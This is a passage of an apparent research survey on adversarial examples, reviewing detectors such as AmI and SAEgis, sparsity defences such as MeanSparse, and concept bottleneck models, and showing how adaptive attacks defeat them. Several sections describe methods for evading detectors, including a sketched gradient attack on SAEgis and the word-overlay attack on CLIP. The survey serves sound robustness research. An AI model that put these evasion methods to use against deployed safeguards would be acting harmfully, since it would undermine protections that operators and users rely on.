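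$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda M(x').$$

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% over a wide range of $\lambda$. The images also evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker didn't need to know that detector's exact parameters.

However, the study covers the reverse problem, in which an image changes a great deal but the classifier keeps its original label. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of about 12, or 24 times the usual budget, which gave the attacker far more room to adjust the activations. The same loss would work for small perturbations, but the 0% figure may not hold for them.

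### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

All these detectors treat activations as numbers, regardless of what they represent. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, tried to use their meaning. They studied VGG-Face, a network that identifies the person in a photograph. An imperceptible perturbation leaves the eyes, nose and mouth as they were, so they argued that a wrong identification must come from neurons that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Their detector, AmI, strengthens the neurons that correspond to recognisable features, weakens the others, and flags the image if the identification changes.

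They used two tests to find the neurons for each attribute. To find nose neurons, they first pasted other people's noses onto a face and kept the neurons in each layer whose activations changed by more than the median amount. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept the neurons whose activations changed by no more than the median. They called a neuron a "witness" for the nose if it passed both tests after a majority vote over ten images. Every layer had fewer than 20 witnesses for each attribute, even layers with 512 neurons.

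To check the witness neurons, Tao and colleagues trained a small network to tell from the neurons' activations whether a picture contained the attribute. The network was right 93.5% to 99.0% of the time on one set of photographs and 84.5% to 97.5% on another set showing different people. Activations from a late layer that others had used to describe faces gave lower accuracy in every comparison. Comparing the witnesses with an equal number of random neurons from the same layers would have been a stricter control, because many neurons may respond when a nose is missing.

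AmI then runs a second copy of the network with altered activations. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in a layer, and $v_{\min}$ the minimum. Each witness activation $v$ becomes

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \left(1 - e^{-(v - v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right) v, \qquad \beta = 60,$$

and any other activation above $\mu$ becomes

$$v' = e^{-(v-\mu)/(100\sigma)}\, v.$$

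AmI increases a witness neuron's activation by about 20% when it is three standard deviations above the minimum, and reduces a non-witness neuron's activation by 3% when it is three standard deviations above the mean. In the pooling layers, AmI also crops the edges of the non-witness channels and stretches what remains back to full size.

Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial images for each attack setting, using seven kinds of attack. AmI detected 94% of them on average, with false alarms on 9.91% of clean images. Its lowest detection rate was 85%, for an attack that adds patterned glasses to the face. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that reduces colour depth and smooths the image, detected 55% on average, with false alarms on 23.32% of clean images.

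Further tests raise doubts about the role of the face attributes. When Tao and colleagues left out the nose witnesses, AmI caught about as many attacks as before in most settings, but false alarms rose to 27.41%. The nose neurons therefore seem to help the altered network recognise clean faces. The attacks may have failed because almost any disturbance of the activations undid them, whether or not it involved noses. The cropping and stretching is one such disturbance, which Tao and colleagues didn't test separately.

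### The re-evaluation of AmI

Carlini (2019) answers the question in its title, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, with a one-word abstract, "No." The original AmI paper stated no threat model, so Carlini asked for the intended perturbation limit and learned it was an ℓ∞ change of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), roughly a third of what most other work allowed.

Carlini's attack picks a wrong identity at random and makes a high-confidence adversarial example against the original network, ignoring AmI. If the altered network gives the same wrong answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker picks another identity and tries again. This worked on every image, with a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate therefore fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which it flagged clean photographs.

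The result conflicts less with the original 94% detection rate than it seems to. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 3%, so AmI would have flagged about 97% of attempts. The original tests measured how often AmI catches one attack, while Carlini measured whether an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through. This attacker needs either a copy of AmI to check each image or a system that allows a couple of dozen rejected attempts. The attack also counts any wrong identity as a success, so someone trying to pass as a particular person would need a different one. However, Carlini expected an attack designed around AmI to be much more efficient.

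High confidence probably helped too, because a wrong label with a large lead is less likely to change when activations shift by a few per cent. Carlini attributes the failure to the evaluation without analysing the mechanism, and urges researchers to find out why attacks fail before calling a defence effective.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended the method in part. They objected that Carlini had counted only missed attacks and had used the default setting, $\beta = 60$. With $\beta = 5$, which strengthens the witnesses much more, AmI caught the examples that had evaded it. But they found that the default setting didn't reproduce the published detection rates. It caught 19% of one group of patch attacks, for instance, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97%. To match the published figures, they had to tune $\beta$ for each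 attack, from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack to expect.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), a later version of the study, also reports false alarms. With $\beta = 5$, AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the original network had classified correctly, or 92%. These images came from failed attacks, so the rate on untouched photographs could be lower. Still, a detector that flags nearly everything will also flag Carlini's examples, so detecting them does little to show that AmI works.

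### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt than the failures of these particular detectors. A detector is robust at budget $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses. The paper shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

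With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most 4/255 to get $\hat{x}$. The new classifier first runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within 8/255 of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always finds one, because the detector accepts the clean image $x$, which is within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from $x$, so the detector labels it correctly.

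The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. It also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. This detector rejects an image if the classifier's label changes anywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, so its accuracy on clean images may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

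Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published detectors. Twelve of these claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's published results implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with detection at 20/255, and therefore a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier Tramèr had for comparison scored 59%. As of April 2026, the RobustBench record was 73.71%, even at the smaller budget of 8/255. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, so their detection rates probably overstated how well the detectors would perform against the worst attack.

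The proof doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible, and the classifier it constructs is extremely slow because it has to search a huge set of images for one that the detector accepts. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally fast classifier. Tramèr considers a sudden breakthrough unlikely, because a lack of training data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and the construction needs no extra data. The proof also requires a measure of size under which two changes combined are never larger than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure for adversarial patches, such as the glasses in Tao and colleagues' tests, doesn't have this property.

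Detection still has an advantage of a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Certified defences show almost exactly this gap. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guarantees 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and one certified detector guarantees 37% at 8/255. The same argument applies to a detector that checks for ears and muzzles. If attackers can't get past it within 8/255, it already contains the information a classifier would need to resist attacks within 4/255.

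### Sparse features in a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a newer detector that looks for features that attacks activate. It adds SAEs to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The model represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens, and the SAE computes feature activations for each one.

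The designers ran 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model. They scored each feature on each image by its highest activation, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of tokens where it was active. They then selected the 256 features whose average score was most elevated on attacked images. For a new image with tokens $T$, the detector calculates

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathbf{1}\big(a_{i,t}(x) > 0\big),$$

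which is the average number of selected features active per token. It flags the image if $N(x)$ exceeds the 98th percentile for clean images, so the target false-alarm rate is 2%. The designers set this threshold with only 100 clean images, so two or three unusual photographs could shift it noticeably.

The tests used two collections of everyday images and one of medical images, each with 100 clean and 100 attacked test images per attack. The table gives the average share of attacked images caught, followed by the false-alarm rate, calculated from the paper's precision and recall. "New images" means the features and threshold came from a different collection. "New attacks" means the features came from an older attack than the ones in the test. The last row shows a comparison method that uses the model's ordinary activations without an SAE.

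| Detector | Same images and attack | New images | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one late layer | 89.9% / 1.7% | 85.3% / 7.5% | 40.7% / 2.0% |
| SAEs, three layers | 97.0% / 2.2% | 96.2% / 7.8% | 95.8% / 1.3% |
| Ordinary activations, three layers | 98.6% / 2.4% | 99.9% / 47.4% | 96.8% / 0.7% |

The SAEs' advantage was that they flagged fewer clean images from a new collection (middle column). Ordinary activations did just as well on familiar images, but they flagged nearly half of the clean images from a new collection. The three-layer SAE detector flagged about 8% on average. In the worst case, it flagged 22 of 100 clean everyday photographs when using features and a threshold from medical images.

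The successful features don't appear to be abstract. The late layer in the first row, which connects the vision part of the model to the language part, missed most of the new attacks when used alone. An SAE on the first vision block caught 90.5% of them. The designers suggest that early layers pick up fine textures and edges, which differ less from one attack to another. SAEgis therefore seems to recognise traces left by perturbations rather than check whether the parts of an object match the label. The SAEs' reconstruction error should rise if attacked images were simply unfamiliar, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked images.

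The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. All three attacks rely on transfer from other models, and none is designed to keep $N(x)$ low. The count has no useful gradient, but the activations it is computed from do. An attacker with access to the model and the SAEs could therefore add the total activation of the 256 features to the loss, and minimize both while changing the model's answer. A first version of this attack might fail, as Carlini and Wagner's did against dropout, but that alone wouldn't show that the detector is robust.

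## Does making internal features sparser help?

The detectors only inspect a layer's activations. A defender can also change the activations by deleting whatever the classifier doesn't need. If attacks work by adding up thousands of tiny changes, as both the linear explanation and the superposition account hold, then deleting tiny changes should weaken the attacks.

Researchers mean different things by "sparse", so evidence about one sparse method may not apply to another. In MeanSparse, many activations take a fixed value. In sparse principal component analysis, each feature depends on only a few pixels. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), only a few features are active for each image.

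### Replacing small variations with the mean

MeanSparse is a post-processing step for networks that already have adversarial training. It adds an operator at the activation functions, which compares each activation $h$ with its channel's mean $\mu$ and replaces it with the mean if the two are close:

$$o(h) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |h - \mu| \le \tau, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

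The threshold $\tau$ sets what counts as close. The name refers to the differences $h - \mu$, many of which become zero even if the activations don't.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and an attack raises one of its activations from 0.56 to 0.64. The operator outputs 0.50 in both cases, so the change doesn't reach the next layer. Without the operator, the same change in 500 activations, each with a weight of 0.01, would shift the next layer's sum by 500 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.4. The method's designers argue that removing these small variations hardly affects accuracy on clean images but strongly weakens perturbations.

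The operator can also make a change larger. If the clean activation is 0.66, the same increase of 0.08 takes it to 0.74, which is more than 0.20 from the mean. The output then jumps from 0.50 to 0.74, three times the original change. An attacker would want to push activations that are just inside the threshold over it. A standard gradient attack is bad at this because the operator's slope is zero inside the threshold, so the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, as with rounded colour values.

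The table compares four networks with and without MeanSparse. The budgets are 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Lowest known, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet-94-16) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 (RaWideResNet-70-16) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet-70-16) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
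| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse raised all four AutoAttack scores, but each later fell below the score of the same network without MeanSparse. According to RobustBench, the lowest CIFAR-10 figures come from AutoAttack's two PGD variants combined with BPDA. The first network scored 0.61 points lower with MeanSparse, a difference of 61 of 10,000 test images, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. The second network scored 2.13 points lower.

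The operator reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60% on the first network and from 93.27% to 93.24% on the second. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a drop from 75.22% to 75.13%. The designers were therefore right that these classifiers hardly need the small variations, but an attacker who takes the operator into account can also succeed without them.

Deleting more activations has not worked better. k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only each layer's largest activations, did far worse under strong attacks. It has a similar weakness at the cut-off, where a slight change can make the smallest activation kept switch places with the largest one deleted, so that the first drops from its full value to zero.

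Sparse weights are different because removing connections doesn't add a step that blocks gradients. A pruned WideResNet-28-10 called HYDRA has 57.14% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. Three unpruned networks of the same architecture, also from 2020 and adversarially trained, score 56.29%, 60.04% and 62.76%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in their training. It suggests that a robust network can stay robust after losing many of its weights, but it provides no evidence that pruning improves robustness.

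### Choosing neurons by what they contribute

MeanSparse selects activations by size, regardless of which class they support. An older method selected neurons by their effect on the answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, defined a neuron's influence as its output multiplied by the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to that output:

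$$\sigma_n = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \varphi_n(x)} \, \varphi_n(x).$$

A neuron with an output of 2 and a slope of 0.05 has an influence of 0.1, the product of the two. In a comparison of 500 ordinary images with their attacked versions, different attacks on a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10 had a similar effect on its last 512 features. The attacks reduced the influence of neurons that had a lot and increased the influence of those that had little. This resembles the promotion and suppression that Xu and colleagues measured.

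Their defence, neuron-level inverse perturbation, tries to reverse the shift. For each image in a clean set, it computes the pixel changes that would strengthen the five most influential neurons and weaken the five least influential, and stores them as a correction. Given a new image, it picks the stored correction whose source image had the most similar pattern among the remaining neurons. It then adds this correction to the new image's pixels, without changing the network, and classifies the result.

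Chen and colleagues tested the defence on images that had already fooled the undefended network. On a CIFAR-10 AlexNet, it restored the right label for about 98% of them on average. Weakening the least influential neurons seemed to matter slightly more than strengthening the most influential ones. On a ten-class animal subset of ImageNet, the defence still corrected over 90% of attacked images when it only weakened neurons, and 88% when it only strengthened them.

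The corrections are not very specific, so their success may not support removing unneeded activations. With ten stored corrections for 1,000 attacked images, the success rate was still around 82%. Many of the attacks may have been fragile enough that a push in any of several directions undid them. The pushes are also large. In an image whose average colour value is 0.5, the formula makes the changes to the most raised and most lowered values differ by 0.5, so at least one value has to move by about 64 steps out of 255.

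The defence's designers tried two ten-step adaptive attacks. One kept every neuron's influence close to its value on the clean image while raising the classification loss. The other made the remaining neurons differ as much as possible from their clean pattern, so that the defence would choose a poor correction. The attacks succeeded on 14.4% to 31.1% of images across three networks.

These figures probably understate the weakness, because both attacks raise the loss on the uncorrected image, while the system classifies the corrected one. A better attack would take the correction into account. The stored corrections are a fixed list, so the attacker can look up the one the defence would choose, add it to the image, take a PGD step against the network on the corrected image, and look up the correction again. This is ordinary PGD with an offset, although the attacker may have to try several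 corrections if the choice keeps changing.

### Features that depend on few pixels

Another option is to limit what each feature can respond to. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which the training images vary most, and describes each image by how much of each pattern it contains. Each pattern normally gives weight to every pixel, but sparse PCA sets most of those weights to zero. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, fed the output of each method to a small classifier and compared the results.

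Their theory covers the case in which the classifier is linear. The projection turns the image $x$ into $Wx$, with one row of $W$ per pattern, and a two-class classifier computes the score $u^\top W x + b$. Its margin $m(x)$ is the score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. No perturbation can change a correct answer if it is smaller than

$$\varepsilon_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1} \quad \text{in the } \ell_\infty \text{ norm, or} \quad \varepsilon_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2} \quad \text{in the } \ell_2 \text{ norm.}$$

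The vector $W^\top u$ gives each pixel's weight in the score, and $\|W^\top u\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of these weights. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in its most harmful direction lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon$ times that sum. The first formula is therefore the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues in reverse, because a smaller sum means a larger safe budget. With more than two classes, the predicted class must pass the same test against every other class.

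Suppose the classifier uses one pattern of length 1 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit. If the pattern covers all the pixels evenly, each has an absolute weight of 1/28, and the absolute weights add up to 28. If it covers only 39 pixels evenly, about 5% of them, each has an absolute weight of 0.16, and the total is 6.2. For the same margin, the sparse pattern's certified ℓ∞ radius is 4.5 times as large, but its ℓ2 radius is the same because both patterns have length 1.

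A real classifier combines many patterns, which can cancel this advantage. With 200 patterns of 39 pixels each, an average pixel belongs to about ten. Its weight in the final score is the sum of about ten terms, and few pixels may have a weight of zero. If the combined weights spread evenly over the image and again have length 1, their absolute values add up to 28, as in the dense case.

Steunou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total weight and argue that zeros in $W$ lower it. But their definition gives every pattern a length of 1, so setting some of its weights to zero makes the others larger, and the limit may not fall. Shrinking all of $W$ wouldn't help either, because the classifier could enlarge $u$ to compensate. Steunou and colleagues do point out that the guarantee also depends on the margin, which sparsity might reduce. Sparser projections can therefore enlarge the certified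 radius, but whether they do has to be measured.

Their experiments replaced the linear classifier with a small network that has two hidden layers. The exact guarantee doesn't apply to this network, but a looser bound does, which multiplies the largest stretch of the projection by the largest stretch of the network. They kept 100 to 200 patterns and trained separate classifiers for PCA and sparse PCA, which had nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images.

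On MNIST, a one-step gradient-sign attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 left the PCA classifier below 80% accuracy and the sparse PCA classifier above 95%. At 0.2, the PCA classifier was close to guessing, while the sparse one got around 70% right. The gap was even larger under 40-step PGD. Sparse PCA also did better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Using more patterns raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

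Gradient masking is less of a concern with sparse PCA than with MeanSparse, because a linear projection passes gradients through exactly. Sparse PCA also kept a slight lead under the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The ℓ2 results are less informative because the perturbations may have been very small. If the stated range of 0.01 to 0.20 applies to them too, the largest had the same ℓ2 length as changing one pixel by a fifth of its range. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, by comparison, allows an ℓ2 length of up to 5.6 on MNIST.

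I find the MNIST gap convincing as a comparison between two projections, but it falls far short of showing that the method is a competitive defence. Steunou and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or compare the method with adversarial training, and the harder of their two tasks has only two classes. A pattern tied to 39 fixed pixels can be useful for digits, because their strokes stay in roughly the same place, but in a photograph a dog's ear can appear almost anywhere in the frame.

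### Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder

An SAE could be a better filter for photographs because it works on activations inside the network, where a feature can respond to an ear in many positions. The defender passes the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ to the later layers in place of a layer's original activations $h$. The encoder's threshold should remove weak interference between features, as the bias did in the toy models.

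Stronger interference still gets through, and an attacker can also activate features directly, without interference. The SAE's training objective does not separate the part of an activation caused by the dog from the part caused by the attack.

The preliminary CLIP experiment by Stevinson and colleagues supports this. Reconstructing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) corrected the classification of few of the attacked images. The attacks targeted the encoder without the SAE, which is the easiest case for a defence. An attacker who included the SAE in the gradient calculation should do at least as well.

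The evidence from language models is more favourable. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that language models with a sparse autoencoder in one layer were harder to attack, even with attacks designed to account for it.

### Sparse features and interpretable features

If an SAE made an image classifier more robust, that wouldn't show that recognisable features were responsible. An SAE limits how many features can be active, discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, and represents the rest with features that a person may or may not be able to name. Any of these changes could disrupt an attack.

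A feature can also be sparse without being meaningful, or the reverse. MeanSparse treats a channel for dog faces exactly like one with no recognisable meaning. Steunou and colleagues describe sparse patterns as easier to interpret because each involves few pixels, but they did not test whether people could recognise the patterns. A pattern of 39 scattered pixels need not form a loop or a stroke. Overall brightness is easy to understand even though it depends on every pixel.

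A controlled experiment could test whether the meaning of the features contributes to robustness. It would compare the sparse autoencoder with a second filter that has the same number of active features and the same reconstruction error, but whose features people can't interpret. The attacker would optimise against each complete system with the same budget. If both systems had the same robust accuracy, the meaning of the features would have made no difference.

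## Do human-named concepts make a classifier harder to fool?

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training, rather than naming features afterwards as they do with a sparse autoencoder. The network then predicts the class using only its scores for those concepts, so if recognisable features protect a classifier, the effect should be measurable in this design.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A common test uses CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The first part of the network, $g$, gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for attributes such as "black wings" or "thick beak". The second part, $q$, turns those scores into a species. Training minimises

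$$L_Y(q(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c),$$

where $y$ is the correct species and $c$ the list of correct attributes. The first term penalises wrong species and the second wrong attributes. In joint training, both parts learn together. In sequential training, $g$ learns the attributes first and stays fixed while $q$ learns the species. A person can also correct a wrong attribute by hand and let the model work out the species again, which is one reason the design appeals to doctors, as Sinha and Zhang (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

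An attacker can try to change the attributes a model predicts or the species it predicts. Suppose a model computes the lead of "raven" over "pigeon" as 2 × (black wings) + 3 × (thick beak) − 3, and counts an attribute as present if its score is at least 0.5. A raven that scores 0.9 on both attributes has a lead of 1.5. If a perturbation lowers "black wings" to 0.4, the lead is still 0.5, so the model predicts a raven without black wings. If a perturbation lowers "black wings" to 0.6 and "thick beak" to 0.55, the lead falls to −0.15, so the model predicts a pigeon even though it still counts both attributes as present.

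Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the second stage would prevent that last result, but it would also mask the gradient.

### Erasing and adding attributes

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) tested the first kind of attack in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. They changed pixels to erase attributes, add false ones, or do both, and required the predicted class to stay the same. Of 500 test images per dataset, they left out those the model already misclassified or described badly.

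The defence is adversarial training in which the attack raises the attribute loss $L_C$ instead of the class loss. In the hybrid version, only the attribute part trains for the first half of training, and the whole network trains for the second half.

The table gives results for the bird photographs. The second column is the number of false attributes added, as a percentage of the number the model originally detected. The third is the overlap between the attribute lists before and after the combined attack, where 1 means identical.

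| Training | Attributes erased | False attributes added | Overlap of lists | Species error, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 | 19% |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 | 24% |
| Adversarial, joint | 32% | 13% | 0.49 | 27% |
| Adversarial, hybrid | 23% | 23% | 0.54 | 28% |

Adversarial training made the attributes much harder to change, but the hybrid version misclassified 28% of unaltered bird images, compared with 21% for the hybrid trained without attacks. Its figure for added attributes is uncertain because an appendix gives 7% for what seems to be the same test.

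Sequential training also gave somewhat steadier attributes than joint training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a jointly trained network ties its attributes to the class through accidental correlations, which an attacker can exploit. When the attack did not target the attribute scores, it erased only 1% of them. Similarly, most of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes kept their accuracy until an attack targeted them.

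For handwritten digits, ten of the twelve concepts name a digit ("is a 4"), and the other two record whether the printed digit has straight or curved lines. The attack on the jointly trained network added more false concepts than the image had true ones, without changing the predicted digit. Every digit has at least two true concepts and lacks at most one of the line concepts, so the added concepts must often have named another digit. For example, the network could classify an image as a 7 while also listing it as a 4.

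On knee X-rays, the concepts are medical findings such as bone spurs, and the model predicts the severity of osteoarthritis. The attack shifted 62% of the findings by more than 2 units in the jointly trained model and 1% in the hybrid adversarially trained one. A false finding could lead to unnecessary treatment even if the severity grade is right, and a defence that protects only the grade would not prevent that.

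The strength of these attacks is hard to judge because the scale of their limit is unclear. The stated limit for the bird photographs is an ℓ∞ change of 0.2, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. But the erasure attack took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it could not have changed any value by more than 0.1. On that scale, the limit would have had no effect, yet doubling it raised the share of erased attributes from 65% to 99%. The limit must use some other scale, so the results can't be compared with those at 8/255.

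### What an attribute score depends on

A network can learn to predict a concept named "black wings" without looking at the wings. In the version of the bird data that Sinha and colleagues used, every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, even if a branch hides the relevant part of the bird. A network can therefore score well by recognising the species from any clue and then listing the attributes that go with it.

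Two studies that Sinha and Zhang review suggest that a concept's score can depend on parts of the image that don't show the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) mapped the pixels that affected each concept score and found that some were irrelevant, such as background pixels. Raman and colleagues (2024) covered the part of the image containing a concept, and the models still gave the hidden concept a score.

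Sinha and Zhang describe a related problem, concept leakage, in which the score for one concept carries other information that helps predict the class, especially after joint training. For example, a faint texture that predicts "raven" could slightly raise the "black wings" score passed to the second stage. The bottleneck limits how many numbers pass through, but not which image patterns produce them. If the first part of the network relies on the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, its attribute scores will be brittle too.

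### Two findings that seem to conflict

Rasheed and colleagues (2024) reported that concept bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, kept higher class accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. They attributed the gain to the bottleneck, which removes variation that the task doesn't need. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare this result with the unstable attributes in *Interpretable but Fragile?* and argue that the two studies measured different things. Their argument seems right even without a new experiment, because one study measured class accuracy and the other held the class fixed while changing the attributes. In the raven example, either the class or the attributes could change without the other.

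Zhang and colleagues then tried to separate the possibilities using an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (a latent vector) into a picture of a bird. They adapted it so that the computation passes through 15 attributes. They could then alter the picture by changing the latent vector slightly or by switching chosen attributes on or off.

The experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network, using only generated pictures on which the two agreed. The bottleneck was added after the network had been trained, and the network was kept frozen. The table shows how often each model kept its original answer under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, with gradients computed through the generator as well as the model.

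| What the attacker changes | Budget | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Attributes | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Attributes | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck made the classifier more robust to latent changes and less robust to attribute changes, though the second difference is too small to mean much if the test used about 200 pictures, as the other experiments did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but gives an attacker a new way to fool the classifier.

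The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The attacker changed the generator's attributes, not the scores inside the bottleneck model, and both classifiers received only the generated image. If a bird's wings change from black to white, it may no longer look like the same species. A model that relies on attributes should then change its answer more readily, and the test would count that as a failure.

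The bottleneck model was no better than the ordinary network at withstanding random changes. Random latent changes of length 0.1 altered the answer for 42.2% of pictures in the ordinary network and 46.6% in the bottleneck model. Switching five random attributes altered it for 77.7% and 80.1%, respectively. The bottleneck model did slightly worse in all nine settings on the bird data, but only the difference for five attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhang and colleagues also applied randomised smoothing to the attributes. For about 99% of correctly classified birds, smoothing could not guarantee either model's answer against even one switched attribute.

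The task affected the results more than the bottleneck did. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily separated classes such as cars and dogs, latent changes almost never altered either model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues then added ten classes that resemble the original ones and applied latent changes of length 0.3. These altered the prediction for 8.0% of pictures with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 6.1% with its bottleneck version. The researchers suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when classes are similar. But in their test of DenseNet-161 on the same task, the bottleneck version did worse, with 10.0% of predictions altered compared with 6.7% for the ordinary network.

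Adding more concepts did not reliably help either. With ten attributes switched, the two models differed by less than half a percentage point with vocabularies of 18, 27 and 36 concepts, and the bottleneck model was the less stable of the two at 36.

These experiments can't show how a concept bottleneck would perform against small pixel changes to real photographs, and Zhang and colleagues say the experiments don't replace tests of that kind. A model trained with its bottleneck from the start might also behave differently. The version they tested took its attribute scores from a frozen network, so the bottleneck could exclude some of that network's fragile features but could not fix them.

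### Classifiers that have to find the parts

An attribute score might not depend on the part it names, so a designer can require the network to locate that part. A part-based classifier divides the image into labelled regions, such as head, wing and tail, and then derives the class from those regions. Its training labels mark which pixels belong to each part, so a hidden wing no longer counts as present.

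Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) combined a network that finds an object's parts with a very small classifier. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduced ROCK, which passes the predicted parts to a separate block that matches them to a category. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) reports that both methods showed signs of better robustness, but only on small datasets that suited them, because few datasets have part labels. It also warns that ROCK's robustness may be overestimated, since one of its steps has no usable gradient. An attack using BPDA would be the obvious way to check this.

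Even with good part labels, an attacker can raise the loss on the predicted parts, just as Sinha and colleagues raised it on the attributes. Part labels make the attack harder in one respect, because the attacker may have to change predictions across a whole region instead of a single score.

PixPNet, a related design, did not help in the generator experiments. It classifies an image by comparing small regions with typical parts learned during training. On the bird pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that moderate random latent noise changed PixPNet's classification 44.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet. PixPNet learns its parts without names or part labels, so this result doesn't directly test Sitawarin and colleagues' approach.

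### When the abstract feature is the way in

An attacker can also exploit a recognisable feature by visibly changing the image. Suppose a classifier has learned that snow suggests a husky. Pasting a patch of snow into a photograph of another dog might change the label. Making the snow feature more stable would not prevent this, because the feature detects the snow correctly and the classifier gives it too much weight.

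In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) used feature-level attacks to find faulty associations in image classifiers, then confirmed those associations by pasting one natural image into another. These changes are plainly visible, so they exceed the small perturbation limits used in the rest of the field. But they can fool a classifier even if every internal feature responds only to what its name describes.

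CLIP, a well-known example, turns images and phrases into vectors and classifies a photograph by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Because its training images often contain writing, it learned to recognize written words too. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the word "Goose" across a picture of a cat makes CLIP label the picture "goose".

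Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described these written-label attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), and linked them to neurons that respond to the same idea in pictures and in text. Because these neurons are so abstract, an attacker has more ways to activate them, including writing a word, which requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

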